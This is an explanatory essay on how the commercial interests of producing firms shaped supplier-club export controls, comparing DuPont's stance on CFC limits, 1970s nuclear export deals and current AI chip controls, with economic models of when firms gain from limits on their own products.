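# How the commercial interests of producing firms help or hinder supplier-club controls: CFCs, nuclear exports and AI chips

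## What is a supplier club, and why do the producing firms matter to it?

A supplier club is a small group of producing countries that agree on common limits on selling a technology. Such a group can form when a few countries make nearly all of a dangerous or strategic product, so a buyer they all refuse has almost nowhere else to go. Governments make the agreement, but the limits apply to the producing firms, the companies that make and sell the product.

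These firms have reacted to controls in opposite ways. DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), supported international limits on them in 1986 and a full phaseout in 1988. A decade earlier, the companies that built nuclear power plants in West Germany and France wanted export orders and pressed for sales that other suppliers, chiefly the United States, wanted to stop. The difference matters again now that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. The firms in that trade are far richer than DuPont's CFC business ever was, and most of them sell to China or would like to.

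### Licences, controls and backfilling

Most controls on foreign sales work through export licences, which are government permissions for a firm to sell a particular product to a particular foreign buyer. Since 2022, for example, firms have needed an American licence to send certain advanced computing chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A licence requirement is looser than a ban because officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and their policy can change greatly while the requirement stays in place. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. A month later the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by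 case.

A one-sided control restricts the firms of one country while foreign rivals remain free to sell. American makers of chipmaking machines were in roughly this position from October 2022 to the middle of 2023, when Washington had restricted their sales to advanced Chinese factories but Japan and the Netherlands had not yet brought in matching rules. Under a common control, all the main producers face the same limits. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, set the same schedule of CFC cuts for the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

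Backfilling happens when a rival takes the sales that a control forces another firm to give up. If an American company may not sell an etching machine to a factory in Shanghai, and a Japanese company sells the factory one instead, the factory still gets its machine, the American company loses the sale, and the control adds very little security. The risk of backfilling is the usual argument for common controls, and it gives both governments and firms a reason to want them. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep critical chipmaking equipment from China.

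Even a common control leaves buyers one alternative, a substitute, which is a different product they turn to when they cannot get the controlled one, whoever sells it. It matters greatly to the restricted firm whether it or someone else sells the substitute.

### The three technologies

Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs around 1930 as a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, to make plastic foam and to clean electronic parts. The stability that made CFCs convenient also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over some years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet sunlight splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases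 the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can repeat the cycle many thousands of times before some other reaction ties it up. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so its loss harms everyone. The amount of harm depends on how many tonnes of CFCs escape worldwide, regardless of who bought them.

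The buyer matters a great deal in nuclear exports because some nuclear technology can be used to make material for bombs. A power reactor splits uranium atoms and turns the heat into electricity, but the reactor alone does not give its owner bomb material in usable form. Two other processes, enrichment and reprocessing, can do so, and specialists call them sensitive nuclear technology. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need around 90%. Enrichment raises the share, and a country that has mastered it for reactor fuel can carry it further. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which also works in a bomb.

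Reactors bring in most of the money in a nuclear export deal, but the danger lies mostly in enrichment and reprocessing plants. In the spring of 1975, when Bonn was about to approve a sale of all three to Brazil, American diplomats warned West German officials that the deal could push other suppliers to offer sensitive technology as a "sweetener" for reactor orders, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*.

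AI chips have a longer chain of producers. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips but has no factory to make them. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, produce about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a specialised component that is in short supply, according to ABC News.

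TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines. The best known are lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines come from ASML and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the chip's layers. A government can therefore control exports of the finished chips or of the machines, and this choice determines which firms lose sales and which rivals could take them.

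### How far each case is a club

The nuclear case fits the definition best. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings that the main exporting countries began in London in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members agree on guidelines and on a list of items that require safeguards, meaning international inspection, and each government applies them through its own licences. The guidelines are not legally binding, and with nearly fifty member governments the group is no longer very small. It still works as a supplier club because countries that could compete for a sale agree in advance on the terms they will all demand.

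Unlike a supplier club, the Montreal Protocol is a treaty open to every country, buyers as well as makers, and nearly every country has joined it. It also limits how much each country may produce and consume, whereas nuclear and chip controls limit who may have the product. It is still comparable because a few firms dominated CFC production. In the mid-1980s a small number of chemical companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, so a bargain among those few governments covered most of the supply. The comparison with chips holds for how firms behave when a few of them dominate a market and limits are coming. It is weaker for denying a product to one particular country, which the CFC negotiators were not trying to do.

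Chip controls rest on separate American, Dutch and Japanese rules. The United States imposed broad licence requirements in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own rules on chipmaking machines in 2023 after talks with the Americans. The three governments have never published a joint text. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that ASML's most advanced machines had already been off limits to China since 2019. Three of the countries that matter most therefore partly coordinate their controls, but each has its own list and licensing office and can change its rules alone.

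Pax Silica, a larger grouping, looks at first sight like the missing club. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of it, called it "an economic security coalition" in remarks the Hudson Institute published. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands and the European Union joined in June. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, attended that month's summit as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

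The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to little. It is a page or two of shared intentions about investment, infrastructure and trusted suppliers. On exports, the signatories agree only that they should help one another enforce "our respective policies" for guarding sensitive technologies, so each government keeps the rules it already had. The declaration contains no common list of restricted goods and no promise to refuse a sale that another member has refused. When the EU signed, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented signing as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed on a trip he had made mainly to argue against an American bill that would restrict ASML's sales to China. He could hardly have done both if signing had meant accepting American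 export policy.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller set of members went somewhat further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that they had China in mind and were worried about key technologies reaching hostile hands. They agreed on shared definitions of what needs protection and proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text sets no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that it leaves implementation open. Neither the Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines, nor Taiwan,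 home of TSMC, signed. Without them the group could not run a supplier club for advanced chips, even if its members wanted to. As of early December 2026, Pax Silica is best seen as a forum where members might one day agree on common limits.

### How firms affect a control

A government that wants to limit a product usually knows less about it than the firms that make it. Officials have to decide which components matter, where to set a threshold and what a limit will cost, and the firms hold much of the information they need. For CFCs, that meant production figures and the likely price of replacements, and for chips it has meant knowing where to set the thresholds. The American rules of October 2022 defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, with the threshold at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800,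 a version of its A100 chip with that speed reduced to 400. A year later the Commerce Department dropped that measure and rewrote the rule. Nvidia had broken no law, but it understood the product better than the officials who wrote the rule and had a strong commercial reason to use that knowledge.

Firms also lobby, and their own governments often make their case to other governments. The machines discussed on Sjoerdsma's June trip account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026, according to Gore-Langton, who cites the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. In 1975, West German officials told the Americans how much the reactor sale was worth. They added that Brazil would not buy the reactors if Bonn held back the enrichment and reprocessing plants, according to the U.S. Department of State telegram. In such cases it is hard to separate the company's interest from the country's.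 ASML is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands, so a Dutch minister may not need much persuading. Firms can also lobby for tighter rules, because a firm already under a one-sided control has good reason to ask for the same limits on its rivals.

Firms also decide whether to develop an alternative. A government can forbid a sale, but it cannot easily order a company to invent something. A company with a replacement ready can give up the old product and keep the customer, but without one it is likely to lose both and will probably oppose the control. Most of the argument over DuPont is about the role of replacements. An alternative can also be a different way of meeting the customer's need. A nuclear supplier can offer guaranteed deliveries of reactor fuel in place of an enrichment plant, and a chip designer can keep its chips in a data centre at home and rent out the computing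 power. Nvidia's worry is that a competitor may supply the substitute, since Huawei also designs AI chips and Chinese customers can turn to it.

Finally, firms do much of the checking. An export licence names a buyer and a use, and the seller usually deals with that buyer, takes the order, arranges delivery and may service the product for years. A reactor is hard to lose track of, and international inspectors visit it. Chips are harder to track, because one fits in a suitcase and may pass through several resellers before anyone switches it on. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of American chips into China, among other subjects, ABC News reports. Governments are looking for ways to check more themselves. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, that would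 use AI to pick out suspicious shipments. But the system would work from cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, according to Bureaucracy Times, and private companies fill in most of those.

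## When does a firm gain from a limit on its own product?

Firms usually object to limits on their own products because they lose sales. But a limit can also raise prices, burden competitors or create customers for a replacement, and some firms gain more than they lose. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when that happens, mostly by studying domestic regulation and environmental rules. Their results also apply to supplier clubs, with the major complication that foreign competitors may escape the limit.

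### Why a firm might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case that regulation serves the regulated. In a 1971 article, he argued that industries want things only the state can supply, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices, while politicians want votes and money. In his account, the two sides trade, and the industry as a rule gets regulation "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* credits the article with undermining the idea that regulation arises only to correct market failures in the public interest.

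Consumers far outnumber producers, so Stigler needed to explain why the producers win. According to ProMarket (2021), he took his explanation from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest do not automatically act on it, because each benefits whether or not they help. A small group can overcome this, since each member has enough at stake to make the effort worthwhile. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses a dollar and has little reason to find out about the rule, while each firm gains $20 million and can afford excellent lobbyists.

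Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the regulated industry is too broad. Another ProMarket essay calls it false as a general claim and true only in "some important cases". Stigler himself allowed exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Export controls are mostly exceptions too, since governments impose them for security reasons and exporters bear the cost.

Olson's logic also explains why such controls are hard to keep. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) use it to classify environmental rules by who gains and who pays. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, the regulated firms benefit and the costs are spread across many people, so the firms lobby for the rule and it tends to last. In an Olsonian situation, a few firms bear the costs and the benefits are spread across many people. The rule is unstable because the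 firms fight harder than the people who each gain a little. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating the losers, so that they have the same reason to accept a rule as firms in a Stiglerian situation.

*On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (Oye and Maxwell, 1993) gave an earlier, blunter version of the argument, describing "cartelization by regulation" and "buying off powerful potential losers". A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output in order to raise the price. Cartels are usually illegal, and their members tend to cheat. A treaty that caps every producer's output can have the same effect on prices, but it is legal and governments police it. Under a ban on sales to one country, by contrast, everyone at home gets a little more security while a few exporters lose significant sums. Unless something makes up the loss, those exporters will probably press for exemptions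 year after year.

Firms that want a rule seldom have to argue for it on grounds of profit. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), gives the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures sent drinkers their way. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and was surprised to meet industry representatives who did not oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. In a supplier club, the Baptists are officials worried about weapons, and the bootleggers are firms with a commercial reason to want the same controls, such as American toolmakers that want their foreign rivals to be bound by them.

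### How a rival's costs become a firm's profit

A firm can gain from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive others out and hopes to recover its losses later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. Regulation is one way to do this. The paper points out that a compulsory product standard may shut out competitors while costing a dominant firm almost nothing.

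Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. When something raises the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit, they produce less. The dominant firm can then charge more, sell more, or both. It gains if the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. With that output held fixed, the price rise is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

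where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to price. Take a dominant firm with half the market, buyers with ε = 0.5 and small firms with εₛ = 1. If a rule adds $10 to the small firms' marginal cost, the price rises by $5, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. If buyers did not respond to price at all, the full $10 would pass through. If they would all walk away at the slightest increase, the price could not rise and the firm would gain nothing.

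Salop and Scheffman add that a cost increase that hits every firm equally can still raise the whole industry's profits. Of the cases in their paper, this is the closest to a cartel run by regulation. It requires barriers to entry, buyers who cannot easily do without the product, and a marginal cost that rises by more than the average cost.

Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), asks how much worse off the rival has to be. Kennard's subject is climate rules, and the basic model has two firms that sell the same good and each decide how much to make. A stricter rule raises both firms' unit costs, but by different amounts. A firm's profit is then

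(α − 2c + k)² ÷ 9

where α sets the level of demand, c is the cost the rule adds to each of the firm's own units, and k is the cost it adds to each of the rival's. The firm's own cost counts twice, so it gains only if the rival's cost rises by more than double its own. With α at 100 and no rule, each firm earns 1,111. If the rule costs one firm 4 a unit and the other 10, the first firm's profit rises to 1,156 and the other's falls to 784. If the better-placed firm has to pay 6 instead of 4, its profit drops to 1,067 and it should oppose the rule, although its rival still suffers more. A small advantage is not enough.

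Aluminium producers differed widely in how much a limit on carbon emissions would cost them. When the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009 to cap emissions and let firms trade permits, Alcoa was among its most vocal supporters. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda, a competitor with a single smelter in Missouri, bought its electricity from a utility that burned almost only coal, and it threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

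Kennard also looked for the pattern among publicly traded American firms, using the share of a firm's competitors in coal-dependent areas to measure how much the bill would cost those competitors. A firm was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill when that share was one standard deviation above average. The firm's own exposure to coal made little measurable difference. This gives the theory some support, but it is a correlation, and only about 0.8% of the firms lobbied for the bill.

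The model's most important case for supplier clubs is a market where some competitors are foreign and the rule does not apply to them. A firm then gains only if the rule raises its bound competitors' costs, on average, by at least N ÷ (M − 1) times as much as its own, where N is the number of firms in the market and M is the number under the rule. The ratio is two in a market of two domestic firms, and it rises to four if two foreign firms outside the rule are added. A firm that is its country's only producer has no bound competitor to gain from, so a rule that binds only its own country can only hurt it. In Kennard's data, the link between competitors' costs and support for the bill does weaken in industries with very heavy import competition, but the difference is not statistically significant.

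### A decision rule, with invented figures

These theories fit into one rule. A firm supports a control when

S + P + R + H > F + B

The gains are S, profit on a substitute; P, the extra profit from higher prices when the control makes the product scarce; R, profit on sales redirected to other buyers; and H, the value of avoiding a harsher rule, which is that rule's cost to the firm multiplied by the chance that it would otherwise be imposed. The losses are F, profit on the forbidden sales, and B, later business lost to rivals that take over those sales.

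A hypothetical firm sells 1,000 machines a year at a profit of $100,000 each, or $100 million in all. A control bars it from selling to a country that buys 300 of them, which puts $30 million a year at risk. One foreign rival makes a machine about as good. If the rival can still sell there, it takes the 300 orders, spends some of the proceeds on research and later wins customers elsewhere, which costs the firm another $10 million a year on average. All figures here and in the table are invented.

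| Situation | Forbidden sales (F) | Lost to backfilling (B) | Gains | Net, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided control | −30 | −10 | 0 | −40 |
| Common control | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Common control, with a substitute to sell | −30 | 0 | +40 (S) | +10 |
| One-sided control, with output sold out | −30 | −10 | +30 (R) | −10 |

Even if the control also binds its rival, the firm loses $30 million and would rather have no control. But if the firm is already under a one-sided control, extending it to the rival would save the firm $10 million a year. A firm's call for tighter limits on its competitors is therefore weak evidence that it wants the limits to exist.

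A substitute can make the control profitable for the firm. In the table, the firm sells the barred customers 200 units of a permitted replacement at a profit of $200,000 each. It breaks even at 150 units, where the replacement earns exactly the $30 million that the control takes away. The firm was not already selling the replacement because customers will not pay more for it while they can still buy the old machine. For the same reason, the replacement may earn nothing under a one-sided control, since the rival goes on selling the old machine and the firm is back at −40. The firm therefore needs both a substitute and a common control to gain, and DuPont's experience with CFCs is the standard example.

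When output is sold out, the firm can send the 300 machines to customers already on its waiting list. It loses nothing this year, and its only remaining objection is the $10 million a year that a stronger rival will cost it later. A modest threat of stricter regulation is then enough to make it support the control. Suppose the firm sees a one-in-four chance that, without this control, the government would impose a harsher one costing $60 million a year. Avoiding that risk is worth $15 million a year, so the firm gains $5 million on balance. A firm with spare capacity would still oppose the control, because the same threat would only reduce its loss from $40 million to $25 million. If demand cools and the waiting list disappears, the first firm also goes back to losing $40 million under the same rule.

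The table leaves out higher prices from scarcity because a ban on sales to one country does not normally make a product scarce elsewhere. If anything, it leaves more machines for the remaining buyers and pushes prices down. A cap on total output, however, can make a product scarce and raise its price. If a common cap cut the firm's sales from 1,000 machines to 700, an extra profit of about $43,000 on each remaining machine would cover the whole loss, even without a substitute to sell. The CFC limits were caps on total output, while nuclear and chip controls are not.

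### What controls have cost American suppliers

The table assumes that a firm with spare capacity finds no other buyers and that rivals pick up the lost orders. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, provides the best evidence on both points. It used a database of commercial relationships to identify the American suppliers of 732 Chinese organisations that the US Commerce Department had put on its export-control lists. It then compared those suppliers, from three years before a listing to three years after, with other American firms in the same industry and size group that also exported to China but did not supply a listed customer.

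Crosignani and colleagues studied 250 events between 2010 and 2022 involving 156 suppliers. A supplier's shares fell by about 2.5%, relative to general market movements, in the 20 days after the government added one of its customers to an export-control list. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Multiplying that by 156 gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion. This figure measures the losses investors expected, not lost sales, but the company accounts also show harm. Compared with similar firms, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment did not fall significantly, and Crosignani and colleagues infer that the controls had not much changed the firms' long-term prospects.

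The suppliers redirected almost no sales to other markets. Over three years their total number of customers fell, their number of US customers stayed about the same, and the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries did not grow. They also lost more Chinese business than the law required. They became 50 to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list, and they formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships with such customers. Some presumably feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed company or be listed themselves. In the decision rule, F should therefore include legal sales that the firm gives up out of caution.

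There is also evidence of backfilling, where other suppliers replace American ones. The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers at home, and revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, most clearly at those in US-allied countries. These allied firms probably make the closest equivalents to American products. That is a problem for a unilateral control, because they are based in the countries that Washington would want in a club.

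The losses that Crosignani and colleagues find in company accounts are probably somewhat overstated, because they counted only cases in which a customer's first listing was also the one that hit the supplier's share price hardest. This excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers, although they report similar but noisier results without the restriction. Nearly all the data also predate the AI boom, so the averages may be a poor guide to how a chip designer with a long waiting list would fare. Because the study compares suppliers under a control with suppliers under none, it supports the claim that one-sided controls are costly but cannot show how much a common control would save.

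The restrictions that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014 give a hint. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) found that the affected firms exported less to Russia, as intended, but also exported less of other products and to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The European Union introduced its own restrictions that summer, so the control was not purely one-sided, but it was still expensive for these firms. That fits the −30 in the table's second row.

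Supporters of controls accept that exporters lose money. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply from the Washington think tank to one of the New York Fed study's co-authors, concedes this but argues that what matters is how firms stand relative to one another. On this view, the real danger is that foreign competitors replace the lost American sales and help China catch up, after which Chinese products displace American ones everywhere. The remedy is to block non-American suppliers as well. This is a reasonable argument about the national interest, but it is less reassuring for the firm, because a common control removes B and leaves F unchanged.

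F can also far exceed sales to the country the government is targeting. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order cutting off foreign access to the leading models of Anthropic, an American AI company, and withdrew it less than three weeks later. The order covered every non-American, including those living in the United States, so in practice Anthropic had to shut the models off worldwide, according to Lawfare.

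### Where the rule fails

The decision rule assumes that a firm knows how a control will affect it, but firms sometimes misjudge this. In 2004 Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a ballot measure requiring more renewable power, but voters passed it. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while the older gas plants it competed with could not, and it gained market share. By 2007 it had joined a campaign for a stricter standard, as Kennard recounts. A government that treats a firm's first objection as a reliable forecast of its losses may therefore give up on a control too early.

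Managers within a firm may also disagree about a limit on its product. Those who run the controlled product stand to lose budgets and perhaps their jobs, those who would sell the substitute stand to gain, and head office may care more about the company's standing in Washington than about either product. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the 1970s DuPont's leadership helped Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draft a law on toxic chemicals while the company was fighting limits on CFCs. Adding up the company's gains and losses shows what would be best for its shareholders, but not which managers will win the argument.

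A firm loses very little by supporting a control that starts late enough. If its factory has years of use left and its substitute is still in the laboratory, it may sincerely want a limit, but only later. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA wanted 10. Under the rule, delay pushes F into the future and gives S time to grow, so the date a firm asks for is often better evidence of its position than its public endorsement.

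## Why did DuPont back limits on CFCs in 1986 and a phaseout in 1988?

DuPont backed a limit on CFCs in September 1986 and a phaseout in March 1988. For nearly all of the eighteen months in between, the company maintained that the science did not justify drastic cuts. An explanation of one decision may therefore not explain the other. The timing is still an open question in business schools, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) has students discuss why the company waited so long.

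### What the aerosol ban cost

In the mid-1970s, when Molina and Rowland's hypothesis became a public issue, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The business was growing, and DuPont's size gave it a cost advantage over smaller producers. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research on the hypothesis and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman estimated that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

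In an advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, DuPont also promised that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss. The text is reproduced in Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997), a hostile but useful collection of the company's public statements. The promise left open what would count as reputable evidence, and *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) argues that DuPont set a very high standard. As late as 1982, one of the company's scientists argued in print that CFCs did not last long in the atmosphere, though DuPont's scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely settled that question in the 1970s.

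Customers began to give up CFCs before the federal government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of them nationwide. European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

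The ban was a one-sided control, and Maxwell and Briscoe put the resulting loss to DuPont and the other American producers at an estimated 20% of the global market. European firms could not backfill the lost orders, because hardly anyone could still sell CFC propellant to American spray-can makers. But the American firms' home market had shrunk while their rivals' had not. Some of the loss would have happened without a ban, since customers were already leaving.

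American producers now had more factory capacity than they could use and could not raise the price of CFCs, which stayed flat for more than a decade after adjusting for inflation. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but that did not restore its earlier profits. By the 1980s the two main products, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned little, and large customers were getting substantial discounts.

### Six years of resistance

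In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits from aerosols to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont responded by helping set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which unusually brought together the companies that made CFCs and those that used them. Linden calls this a masterstroke of lobbying. A few large chemical companies had limited influence in Congress, but there were small refrigeration and air-conditioning businesses in every district. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island remembered "a parade of CFC users coming through" to tell him what a ban would do to them.

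The pressure then eased for other reasons. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives.

One section of the Academy's 1983 report suggested that ozone losses might be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientific meetings that the market was "mature". In 1984 Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, said in a lecture that the market was growing. A DuPont manager in the audience told him his figures were scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right. Linden reports that output was rising by roughly 7% a year. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the industry, later accused it of lying. A DuPont environmental manager said in its defence that the figures for 1980 to 1983 looked flat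 once smoothed. But those years included the deep recession of 1982, so they were a poor guide to the trend.

### September 1986: a limit

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody yet knew whether chlorine from CFCs was responsible, but the "ozone hole" put the subject back in the news. In March 1986 EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies that all found CFC production would grow unless governments limited it.

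That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a systematic review. They ran scenarios of rising CFC production through models much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and nearly all showed a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

DuPont waited for the Alliance to change its position before announcing its own change. In a position statement sent with a letter dated 26 September 1986, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But it said that scientists could not say what rate of growth would be safe and might need decades to find out, so it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. It asked governments to agree on a limit under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty that had set up cooperation on ozone without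 restricting any chemical. It did not propose a reduction or a phaseout.

A freeze fell far short of what regulators wanted. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a freeze still implied an eventual phaseout, because customers in growing markets would not stay with a product that might run short. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly a phaseout would follow, and DuPont wanted to go slowly. In 1987 it was still telling Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

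The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further than DuPont had asked. It would freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and, by mid-1999, another 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont supported the treaty but still said that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction.

### March 1988: a phaseout

On 4 March 1988 Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its 1975 pledge, but that scientific evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

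Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, published its findings. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Existing models had predicted losses in the long term, but these had already happened, and over heavily populated areas. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed told the head of DuPont's Freon division, which made the company's CFCs, that production would have to fall almost to zero for the ozone layer to recover. Senior management accepted this within a week, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

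DuPont committed to an orderly transition by the turn of the century, a generous deadline that let it keep selling CFCs for up to twelve years. It was still taking a risk, because its replacements were at least five years from the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company had recently begun a two-year safety test of a promising substitute for a CFC cleaning solvent, but the substitute proved highly toxic to laboratory animals well before the test was over.

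### Did new science change DuPont's mind?

DuPont attributes its change of position to scientific evidence. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, wrote after the announcement that the company's position had evolved over the years with the best available scientific information (*Du Pont's position on CFCs*, abstract). Heckert recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Dwight Bedsole, another DuPont official, testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision.

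Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives a broader version of this explanation that relies less on DuPont's own account. Haas interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and argues that an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials shaped both the timing and the strictness of CFC rules. Its members gathered evidence, presented it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them form their policies. By influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation that every other government and firm faced. McFarland illustrates how this could work, since he took part in the scientific assessment and then advised his employer, DuPont, on how to respond.

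DuPont's September 1986 statement backing limits on CFCs cited 20 years of measurements showing no persistent change in total global ozone. According to Montague, in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, a spokesman credited the new position to recent findings and to the ozone loss over the South Pole, but the statement itself relied on neither.

The atmospheric models had not changed much, but DuPont no longer assumed that the CFC market would stay flat. It now accepted that emissions of three to five times the current level would cause significant ozone loss. At the 7% annual growth that Linden reports, output would triple in about 16 years and reach five times its starting level in about 24. As the largest seller of CFCs, DuPont could have corrected its forecast earlier than anyone. The June review may well have been sincere, but it cannot explain why the company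 took until 1986 to revise its assumption about growth.

The scientific explanation fits DuPont's 1988 decision much better than its 1986 one. DuPont rejected dramatic cuts on 4 March, the panel reported on 15 March, and DuPont announced a phaseout on 24 March. Nothing else in those twenty days seems likely to have caused such a large change in the company's position.

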